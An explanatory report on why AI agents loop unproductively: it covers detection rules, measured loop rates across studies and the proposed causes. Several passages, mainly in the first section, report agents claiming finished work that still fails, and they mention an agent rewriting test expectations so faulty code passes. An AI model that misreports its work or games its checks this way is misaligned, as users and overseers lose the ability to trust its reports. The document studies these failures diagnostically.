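# Why AI agents loop unproductively on novel problems and when humans must step in

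## How an AI agent works and where it can stall

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. While a chatbot can suggest a correction to a broken program, an agent can open the files, change them, run the program and see the result, perhaps hundreds of times, before it hands the work back. Much of the research on agents concerns software, partly because a computer can easily check whether a repaired program works.

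Agents also get stuck. An agent may repeat a failed change, rewrite its work without improving it, or report success when the program still does not run. Unless a person notices and steps in, the time and money spent are wasted.

### The cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. Ordinary software first combines general instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's request into a text called the context. This is all the information the model has when it chooses its next action. The model then produces either a closing message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.

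The model cannot run that command itself. The software around it, known as the harness, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole text back to the model. One action and its result make up a step. The steps continue until the model writes a message that doesn't call a tool, and control then returns to the person. A turn is everything the agent does between one human input and the next, and it can contain hundreds of steps.

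The context therefore grows with every step, and failed attempts stay in it alongside successful ones. Each model can process only a limited length of text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in the documentation for its agent software that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when this happens.

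The harness also affects how well the agent works. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) tested three small, freely downloadable models on the same 100 software repairs in six harnesses. One model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, solved 63 of the tasks in the OpenHands harness and 19 in AutoCodeRover. Even with one attempt per task, a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. Success and failure depend on both the model and the harness, so it is risky to credit or blame the model alone.

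### A repair that succeeds

Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a small job from start to finish. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. A test is a short program that runs one part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens auth.ts and the file that contains the tests, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports that it fixed the bug. (Anthropic's documentation counts each of the model's four replies as a "turn", but in the sense used above, the whole job is one turn.) The full record of the steps, including every command and output, is called the trajectory, and researchers have to read it to learn why an agent failed.

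The job goes smoothly partly because it is a verifiable task, meaning anyone can check success easily and reliably, here by running a command. Much other work can't be checked this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that experts may disagree on whether a research report is comprehensive.

The cycle itself has no built-in end other than the model's closing message, so people who run agents set a budget, which is a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If the user in the example had allowed only two replies, the harness would have stopped the run after the agent had read the files but before it had changed anything. Research budgets are larger. Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) stopped each attempt in *IDE-Bench* after 100 iterations, and Zhao and colleagues allowed 262,144 tokens of output. A larger budget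 lets the agent finish some work that a tighter one would cut off, but it also allows a great deal of useless repetition.

### Two meanings of "loop"

Engineers call this whole cycle "the agent loop", so in their vocabulary every agent loops, including the one that repaired auth.ts in a few steps. That agent was right to run the same test command twice, because the code had changed in between. Some people add further loops on purpose. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a feature in which the user states a goal, such as a speed score of 90 for a web page, and a second model sends the agent back to work each time it tries to stop before reaching the goal, up to a set number of tries.

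An unproductive loop is a stretch of repeated or near-repeated actions that brings neither progress nor new information. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, a guide from a company that sells programming tools, contrasts two web server errors. Error 503 means that the server is temporarily unavailable, so sending the same request again makes sense. Error 400 means that the request itself is faulty, so an agent that sends it twenty times unchanged will learn nothing after the first attempt. A change to auth.ts that leaves all three tests failing may still rule out a possible cause, and an agent that uses this information to choose its next change is not in an unproductive loop.

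### What agents could do by late 2026

The stalls described below happen to agents that are otherwise very capable. By late 2026 the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and some people ran them in large teams. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of sixteen agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that kept the result from compiling. Willison (2026) gives the cost as around $165,000 at list prices and notes that Anthropic's own programming agent has run on the new version since June. However, Sumner works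 for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and one success doesn't show how often agents succeed. *Multi-step SWE*, by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), measures success rates on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests with a budget of two to four hours apiece. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, fully met 56.8% of the individual requests but completed the entire chain in only 18.5% of its attempts.

### Four ways to stall

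In the auth.ts example, the agent's first edit might leave the same three tests failing. The agent then applies the same edit, reruns the tests and gets the same result. JetBrains uses almost exactly this case to illustrate a stuck agent. The basic cycle doesn't prevent this repetition, because the harness runs every call the model makes. Without an added check, the run ends only when the budget runs out. The check can be simple, since a program can easily spot identical commands. JetBrains suggests treating the third identical call in a run as a warning, except for commands that repeat by design, such as those that check whether a long job has finished. Stalls of this broad kind are common in weaker agents. Of the 1,100 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 386 ended in stalling, ineffective repetition or an exhausted budget. The category is mixed, however, and some of those agents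 may just have needed more time.

An agent can also make a different change every time and still make no progress. Suppose one edit to auth.ts makes two tests pass and breaks the third, and the next edit repairs the third and breaks the other two. After ten such edits the code is no better than after one, but a check for identical calls finds nothing because no edit command repeats exactly. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the trajectories of seven models, including GPT-5 and several Qwen3 models, trying to fix real bugs from public Python projects. They examined 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong repair. In 266 of these, the agent had edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived into the final version. In another 97, an edit partway through resembled the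 correct repair, but a later edit overwrote or damaged it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs in each group depends on where they set their thresholds. Five of the cases do not depend on any threshold. In each, the agent produced a fix identical, character for character, to the one in the project's own history, and then discarded it. All five discarded fixes passed the tests when the researchers submitted them. These agents were able to fix the bug but failed to recognize the fix and stop.

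High token use is not a reliable sign of this kind of stall. Mateega and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 used about 1.16 million tokens for each task it solved, against 182,000 for Grok 4.1 Fast, and they considered such figures consistent with agents that keep producing and testing repairs without converging. But Claude Opus 4.5 used even more, about 1.35 million, and was the most consistent model in their test from one attempt to the next. Because an agent making progress can use as many tokens as one that is stuck, only the trajectory can be used to distinguish them.

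Now suppose that auth.ts is correct but rejects valid logins because another file gives it the wrong time, so every login seems to have expired. The failing tests and the user both mention auth.ts, so the agent edits that file. Each edit may be new and look sensible, but none can properly repair the program. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, calls this error "wrong localization", meaning that the agent edits a place that is not on the path to the fix and leaves the actual defect untouched. How often it happens varies greatly with the model. In Kim and colleagues' Python trajectories, not opening enough of the relevant files accounted for 6.7% of GPT-5's failures and 41.1% of those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Across all seven models, the share rose from 19.3% on the Python bugs to 47.0% on a second collection that mixed four programming languages.

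The cause may also lie in the agent's own earlier work, which is even harder to suspect. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage, agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chains of requests, where agents met 70.2% of the requests that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of that gap must arise because some projects are harder than others throughout. Starting each request from correct code would separate the effect of earlier errors from that of project difficulty, but Zeng and colleagues have not yet run that comparison.

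The last way to stall is to stop early and report success. The agent edits auth.ts, writes that the bug is fixed and stops, but the program is still broken. A step limit doesn't catch this, because the agent has most of its budget left. Zeng and colleagues found that strong models usually failed this way in the autumn of 2026. Only 12% of failed requests ran close to the time limit. In 52%, the final report described the request as complete and named no failing check or missing part. In another 26%, the agent listed specific faults, so the user at least knew where to look, but it stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

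An agent's confident report is weak evidence that its work is correct. When agents reported completion without reservations, their work still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all requests. The failure rate for these unreserved reports differed by model and was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7.

An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. Often it has checked its work, but not thoroughly enough. In one of the cases from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages and passed every test available to it. Only two of those tests covered a feature called floats, which the program sized wrongly, while the hidden tests included 22 on floats. Tests that the agent writes for itself are even weaker evidence, because an agent that has misread the instructions will repeat the mistake in its tests. In the auth.ts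 job, the agent could even change what the tests expect until the faulty code passes, an error that *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* lists separately. A long conversation can also trigger a false report. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, and that engineers changed the harness to clear the context before that point.

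Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests, so the person who asked for the work finds the fault by using it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real working sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place and everything worked. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately produced an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a similar case in which an agent said it had made sure that some missing database tables would be created. The new code ran but discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out, because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user had restarted the server, met the same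 errors and complained.

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). A report can misdescribe a detail of work that succeeded, so this is not the share of failed jobs. But the finding does mean that a user who reads only the closing message cannot tell whether the agent that edited auth.ts has finished the job or stalled.

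## Repetition without progress: definitions and measured rates

An agent that keeps applying the same failed edit to auth.ts is easy to recognize as stuck. Most cases are less clear, and researchers who count loops do not all count the same thing.

Under the definition above, an unproductive loop must meet three conditions. The actions recur, either exactly or with trivial changes. The work is no closer to its goal at the end than at the start. The results give the agent no new reason to act differently. A program can check the first condition by comparing text, but it usually can't check the other two, because that requires judging how close the work is to completion and what each result implies. The studies below therefore mostly count repeated actions and treat them as a sign that the other two conditions hold.

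### What a program can detect

The simplest rule flags identical actions in a row. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government AI safety institutes, counted a "repetitive action" whenever an agent called the same tool with identical arguments at least three times in a row. Arguments are the details the model supplies with a call, such as a file name. The rule takes little compute, but it misses loops in which an agent alternates between two calls.

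A sliding window closes that gap. The harness keeps a list of the last *w* steps. After each step, it counts how many steps in the list, including the latest, have the same tool, arguments and result as the latest, and it raises a warning when the count reaches *k*. With *w* = 6 and *k* = 3, an agent that alternates A, B, A, B, A triggers the warning on its fifth step. Comparing results as well as calls avoids flagging an agent that reruns its tests after every edit and gets different failures. A wider window catches longer cycles but raises more false alarms.

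Other researchers define a loop by where the agent is rather than what it does. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. They counted a game as a loop if the model visited any page more than once. This definition is loose enough to include both of the following games by Gemini 3. In one, it clicked from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15, then chose "Ephesus" at step 26 and went on to win. In the other, it went back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two places in India, from step 8 to step 30 with only a few detours, and lost.

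*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents improve during a task, is stricter. An agent completes a cycle when it leaves a state and returns to exactly the same state, with no smaller cycle inside. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one action. The cycle becomes a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it, with the same actions and the same states. The loop ratio is then

loop ratio = (number of actions in repeated cycles) ÷ (total number of actions).

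Suppose an agent in a maze makes ten moves, and four in a row run into the same wall. The first of the four is a cycle and the other three repeat it, so the loop ratio is 3/10, or 30%. The first collision doesn't count, which makes sense because the agent could have learned from it that the wall was there.

The formula also counts alternating between two states as a loop, but the pseudocode published with it appears to miss this case, because it overwrites its record of the latest cycle at every step and so never finds two matching cycles in a row. If the program that produced the results works the same way, the ratios mostly count actions that changed nothing, and the true figures are higher.

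The last approach compares the agent's written reasoning. Seah and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is usually the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. They called the reasoning "stagnant" when consecutive passages scored above 75%. One agent announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, then repeated the announcement word for word at turn 72. The measure works well for such cases, but when an agent restates a failed plan in new words, the score is low and the repetition goes undetected.

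The table applies each rule to three situations.

| Rule | Alternating between two pages | Checking on a slow job | Thirty reworded searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call three times running (Seah and colleagues) | Not detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Same call and result three times in the last six steps | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Any page or state visited twice (Ziomek and colleagues) | Detected | Detected | Only if a results page recurs exactly |
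| Same cycle repeated at once (*TIDE*'s formula) | Detected | Detected | Not detected |
| Consecutive reasoning more than 75% alike (Seah and colleagues) | Only if the wording recurs | Only if the wording recurs | Only if the wording recurs |

### Three hard cases

The middle column is a false alarm. Suppose an agent starts a twenty-minute job and checks its status every minute. The calls and replies are identical, but the agent is behaving correctly because the job advances by itself. The harness can exempt status checks, as JetBrains suggests, but then an agent whose job crashed in the third minute might keep checking forever. A limit based on the job's expected duration works better. In this case, it would allow twenty-five checks but not two hundred.

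Some software repeats itself on purpose. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) ran on OpenClaw, a program that by default wakes an agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent sends a fixed all-clear message, so a quiet day can produce 48 identical replies without anything being wrong.

Retrying after a network fault is harder to judge, because the error message may not reveal whether the fault is temporary. In the joint testing exercise, both models failed all ten attempts at one task. Seah and colleagues trace a failure on that task to a file download, where the agent's machine could not find the website's address. On an ordinary computer that error often clears within seconds, so one or two retries make sense. Here the file opened normally in a web browser, so the error probably came from restrictions on the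 test machine that no number of retries would have overcome. Each identical failure makes a temporary fault less likely, so a request that was worth retrying once can be pointless by the twentieth attempt.

Reworded searches pose the opposite problem. An agent that sends thirty slightly different queries never repeats a call, and a word-based similarity measure catches only some of them. If one word in a four-word query is replaced, the two versions share three of five distinct words, and that score of 60% is below the 75% threshold. Comparing the search results is more useful. The agent is in an unproductive loop if all thirty searches return the same ten pages, but it may just be thorough if most of them return something new and relevant.

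An agent can vary its actions without making progress. Seah and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15. One model's number of distinct tool messages grew by about 142%, while its average score fell by about 39%. A rule that rewards an agent for trying something different each time would have favored the higher temperature, despite its lower score.

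### Repetition in the joint testing exercise

For the cybersecurity part of the exercise, public bodies from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two openly released models, identified in the report only as Model E and Model F. The tasks were hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text, with 79 from Intercode and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. In the standard setup, each model had ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

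Model E made the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Their rates of stagnant reasoning differed much more, at 55.3% for Model E and 3.6% for Model F.

Model F looped less partly because it quit sooner. It abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10% and often continued until it ran out of tokens, including in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling Model E's token budget to 5 million barely raised its success rate, which is good evidence that much of its persistence was unproductive. Model E was still, if anything, the better agent, solving 67.5% of Intercode attempts in one comparison, against 56.5% for Model F. A low repetition rate can mean that an agent quits early, so it needs to be read together with the success rate.

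The counts are also imperfect. As an example of repetition, the report cites an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a session three times. If the session was a text adventure, those commands may have taken the agent to three different places. Faulty test machines may also have caused some of the repetition. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

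### Loop ratios by model and environment

*TIDE* tested 17 models in five simulated environments. Three are puzzles: BlocksWorld (rearranging stacked blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sudoku. In the other two, AlfWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (finding products in an online shop), the agent must gather information as it goes. The table gives the loop ratio, in percent, for six of the models.

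| Environment | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 51.0 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FrozenLake | 63.3 | 32.0 | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AlfWorld | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WebShop | 17.5 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

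These figures are shares of actions, so they can't be compared directly with the joint exercise's shares of attempts. An agent that repeats itself three times in a hundred-step run adds one attempt to the joint exercise's count but very little to a loop ratio.

In *TIDE*'s measurements, this kind of loop was mainly a problem of smaller models. The two DeepSeek and two Gemini models never spent more than 1% of their actions on loops in any of the five environments. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones in the same family, but the larger Qwen3 model looped more than the smaller one in FrozenLake. The environment mattered too, since gpt-oss-120b hardly looped in the puzzles but spent more than 9% of its actions on loops in the household and shopping tasks. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that loops are widespread in current models and that larger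 models in the same family consistently loop less.

Agents that operate a phone or desktop computer through its screen did much worse. *TIDE* calculated their ratios from existing recordings. On Android phone tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for such work, had a ratio of 44.8%, and the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B had 32.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a ratio of 1.4% on OSWorld and 21.6% on WindowsAgentArena, both desktop tests. In OSWorld, clicks made up about half of the looped actions for four of the five agents examined, which suggests that these agents often missed the right spot on the screen.

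Part of the difference may come from the method. In the text environments, two states had to match exactly. For screens, a program checked whether two screenshots were nearly identical, and it could have missed a small but important change such as a ticked box.

### Loops and recoveries in the Wikipedia game

Ziomek and colleagues' game shows what happens to stronger models when the task gets harder. At each step the model saw the name of the current page, the target, up to 50 links and every page it had already visited, so it always had the information it needed to notice a repeat. It had 30 clicks to reach the target. The shortest route took 3 or 4 clicks in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium ones and 7 or 8 in hard ones.

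Gemini 3 Pro revisited a page in 13% of the easy games and still won 62% of those. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73% of the medium games, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of the games where it looped, compared with 17% for Llama. In the hard games, Gemini 3 looped 86% of the time and recovered in 10% of the games where it did.

Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games, but the paper gives two different recovery rates, 1% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The appendix figure is more likely to be right because the model won 18% of all hard games. With a recovery rate of 1%, it would have won only about 9%, even if it had won every game without a loop.

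Ziomek and colleagues found that models that looped more won less, in almost exact proportion. This does not prove that loops cause losses, because a model that wins in eight clicks has little opportunity to revisit a page, while one that is losing uses all 30. Gemini 3 revisited a page in every hard game it lost. The recovery rate is more informative because it shows what a model does after it has gone wrong. Gemini 3's recovery rate fell from 62% in easy games to 10% in hard ones, although part of that drop must come from the longer distance left to cover after a mistake in a hard game.

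### Starting from a history of repeats

A model that rarely enters loops may still be bad at leaving them. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to leave loops separately. They let agents work on websites and software repairs, then froze selected runs at a point where the history already contained repeated actions. Each tested model received the same history and had to choose the next action. The right response was to recognize the repetition and try an alternative. A second model, o4-mini, judged the answers.

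Among the eleven models that completed the test, the rate of clear failures ranged from 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o failed in 34.5% of cases. All eleven date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Small differences between their failure rates mean little, because the judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 76% of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark.

Model size made little difference. The failure rate was 35.1% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and 31.2% for the one with 72 billion. But *TIDE* found that the larger model in a family usually looped far less. Larger models may be better at avoiding loops but not much better at escaping them once the context is full of repeats. This would explain both results, but it is a conjecture because the studies used different models and tasks. It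 is consistent with the idea that failed attempts in the context encourage further repetition.

The frozen histories make the comparison fair, but they can't show how often loops occur in practice, because a strong model might never have produced the history it had to continue.

### Loops that program code causes

Flaws in the software around a model can also keep an agent looping. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for such flaws in 6,549 public agent projects written in Python. Their tool searches code, without running it, for places where a program can call a model or a tool repeatedly with no effective limit. It reported 74 suspected flaws, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

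A typical case is LiteRAG, which requests a plan from a model and, if it can't parse the reply, ignores the error and tries again, with no limit on retries. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar flaw. When the model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, so the context grows with every failure. Of the 68 confirmed flaws, 17 involved unlimited retries, 16 unlimited tool calls and 14 conversations between agents of unlimited length.

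Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on one agent's steps does not end a loop if an outer part of the program keeps restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's own output is also unreliable, because the model may never produce that output.

The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched, but this figure does not measure how often running agents loop. A flawed program may work well for months until a malformed reply triggers a loop. The search also left out repetition that is not visible in the code, such as an agent that keeps choosing the same bad edit.

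The two causes differ in what would end the loop. If an agent repeats a failed edit, a better choice by the model would end it, while a step limit would only limit the number of repeats. If a program requests the same plan forever, a better model might avoid triggering the flaw, but only a change to the code can guarantee that the program stops.

Some loops are caused by both the model and the software around it. The agent that twice announced it was giving up was trying to use the tool that ends a run, but the run did not end. Seah and colleagues count this as stagnant reasoning by the model, but the software may have been partly at fault.

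### The strongest models of late 2026

The newest models with loop rates in these studies are Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Stronger models have since replaced them, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Agents still got stuck in loops in early 2026. Shapira and colleagues gave agents running on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 their own email accounts and computers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One of the eleven resulting case studies concerns looping and wasted resources. The study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

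The programming requests that Zeng and colleagues set give an indirect clue to how common endless loops were in the autumn of 2026. An agent caught in an endless loop would normally run until the time limit stopped it. Only 12% of failed requests came close to that limit, so endless loops can explain at most about an eighth of the failures. That figure does not cover shorter loops, including any that the agent ended by wrongly declaring the work complete.

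## Why failed attempts lead to more of the same

After a failed edit to auth.ts, the model sometimes makes the same edit again, even though its context contains both the edit and the failed tests. Researchers have proposed several causes. More than one may contribute to a single loop, but they call for different remedies.

### Repetition that feeds itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, always picks the most probable one. Long before agents existed, models that used it would get stuck repeating a single sentence.

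In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put up to 100 copies of a sentence into a model's context and measured the probability the model assigned to each word of the next copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of the words had become more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. This happened even with strings of random words. The probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with. A model assigns high probability to its own output, so it is especially likely to repeat it.

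In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found a similar process in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as computing square roots to hundreds of digits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking turned on looped on about 5%. In a model they examined closely, attention (the weight a model gives each earlier token when choosing the next) fell mostly on the start of the text and the most recent part. Once the recent part consists of repeats, it makes another repeat more likely.

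This explains why loops last, but not what causes the first repeat. Duan and colleagues found that the models' ideas began to repeat before their wording did. A detector that monitored the models' internal activity predicted 64% to 76% of sentence loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal runs.

An agent has something these models lacked, which is an error message after each failed attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether the message discourages a repeat in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate tool calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, which splits the change into two parts:

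change in log-probability of the failed call = effect of having the call in the context + effect of marking it as failed.

The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total. Marking it as failed had little effect, though in program repair it made a repeat slightly less likely. The error therefore affected these models' output, but the tendency to copy was much stronger. The models tested are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger models tested, so 0.54 is probably far too high for a leading model.

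### An easy step in place of a hard one

Another explanation, from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), starts with what a model failed to learn. Suppose that at some point in a type of problem, the training examples move forward 70% of the time and return to an earlier point 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn because it is always the same step. The correct way forward differs from problem to problem. A model that can't tell which of *n* possible steps is correct does best in training by dividing the 70% equally among them. If *p* is the share of the easy step, the model learns

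probability of the easy step = *p*, and probability of each forward step = (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step has probability 0.30 and each forward step has probability 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the agent therefore takes the easy step, ends up back where it was, and takes it again, even though the examples usually moved forward.

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze of this kind, with a start, a junction and five paths. Under greedy decoding it often shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. In a maze with shorter paths, where the correct choice was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the models after finding a software error.)

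Real models show the same pattern on problems from a high school math contest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest third of the problems and 13% of the easiest third.

The researchers also cut off one of the small model's answers just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue from there. The text was already repetitive, but the larger model made substantial progress. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can make progress even when the text it continues is repetitive.

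A variant of the maze provides evidence that copying is not the only cause. In its training examples, the path was picked at random from the five available, so there was no hard choice to learn, but the model still kept returning to the same one or two paths. Copying could explain why its first choice stayed the same. But its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same from one visit to the junction to the next 60% of the time. Some of the model's preferences must therefore persist without being copied from its earlier choices.

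### Errors in the context

Models become less accurate as a task goes on, which could be because the context grows longer or because errors accumulate in it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these two causes. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. In every round it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge.

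The researchers then wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of them wrong, and checked the 100th answer. They counted it as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically produce a new one. If all the earlier answers are right, any fall in accuracy since the first round must come from the length of the history. Any difference in accuracy between equally long histories with different shares of errors must come from the errors.

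Both effects appeared. Length barely affected very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

That last result does not hold everywhere. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models problems either alone or with wrong solutions, and told them to check any solutions first. On four sets of contest mathematics, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 27 to 38 percentage points. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4, but each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so losses that small may be due to chance. Correct solutions in the context generally helped, so the extra length does not explain the losses. Telling the models that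 the solution was wrong did not eliminate the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts still resembled the wrong one in structure.

The two studies may differ because the thinking models in the running-total task saw only their earlier answers, without the working, while those in Cheng and colleagues' test saw a full wrong solution to the problem they were solving. The full solution gave them much more to imitate. An agent that has just failed to repair auth.ts is closer to the second situation, because its entire failed edit is still in the context.

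Evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this kind of error-driven decline. But reading these records can't show whether an early error caused a later one or whether the same weakness caused both.

### A missing idea

An agent may also repeat itself because it has nothing better to try. If auth.ts is correct and another file supplies the wrong time, an agent that never considers the clock will eventually run out of new edits. The loop is then a symptom of the missing idea, and the agent would have failed even without looping. This explanation fits the *Circular Reasoning* study, where loops tended to begin when the model could not find a solution but kept going. It also fits the higher loop rates on hard mathematics problems.

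If this explanation is right, breaking the loop without giving the model new information should not help. Pipis and colleagues' maze results are mixed. When the training examples never tried a wrong path, raising the temperature to add randomness ended most of the looping, but accuracy rose only to about 20%, the level of guessing. When the examples sometimes tried a wrong path and turned back, the trained model succeeded about 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, far more often than under greedy decoding. This model had learned to try other paths, so looping was what held it back under greedy decoding.

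### A harness that loses the record

An agent can also repeat a failed edit because its context no longer shows the earlier attempt. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its programming agent, Claude Code, to delete the model's older thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude kept working but had less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic says this made the model seem "forgetful and repetitive", and it fixed the bug on April 10.

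The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 without altering the models themselves, which is good evidence that a harness can cause repetition on its own. But the harness can't explain every loop. In Ziomek and colleagues' Wikipedia game, the models could see every page they had visited and still revisited pages.

### False reports and fewer loops

The best way to separate these causes is to change one thing and see whether the loops stop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) did this after an unexpected result in a robot experiment. OpenAI's o1 controlled an arm that had to open a box with four moving parts, some of which blocked others. It opened the box in 80% of trials whether it was given ordinary camera images or an exact written description of the parts. It reached that rate by the 11th step with images but only by the 15th with the description, even though it misjudged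 the results of its moves far more often with images. With only ten trials of each kind, the difference in speed may be chance, but it suggested that the mistakes were helping.

They tested this idea in a simulation with GPT-4o. After each move, the software reported the opposite of the true result with a set probability, while the box worked normally. With accurate reports, GPT-4o opened the box in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it opened the box in about two-thirds of trials, 2.85 times as often. Above 40%, the success rate fell.

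Loops tended to be less common when success was higher. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials without noise contained a loop, and the rate was about 26% lower at the noise level where success peaked. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

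This correlation does not show that loops cause failure. As in the Wikipedia game, a failing trial lasts longer, here up to 20 steps, which leaves more time for repeats. A model that misunderstands the box is also likely to both repeat itself and fail. The researchers controlled the noise, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that noise raised success. But they did not control the loops, and false reports may have helped in some other way, such as by leading the agent to retry a part that had since come free.

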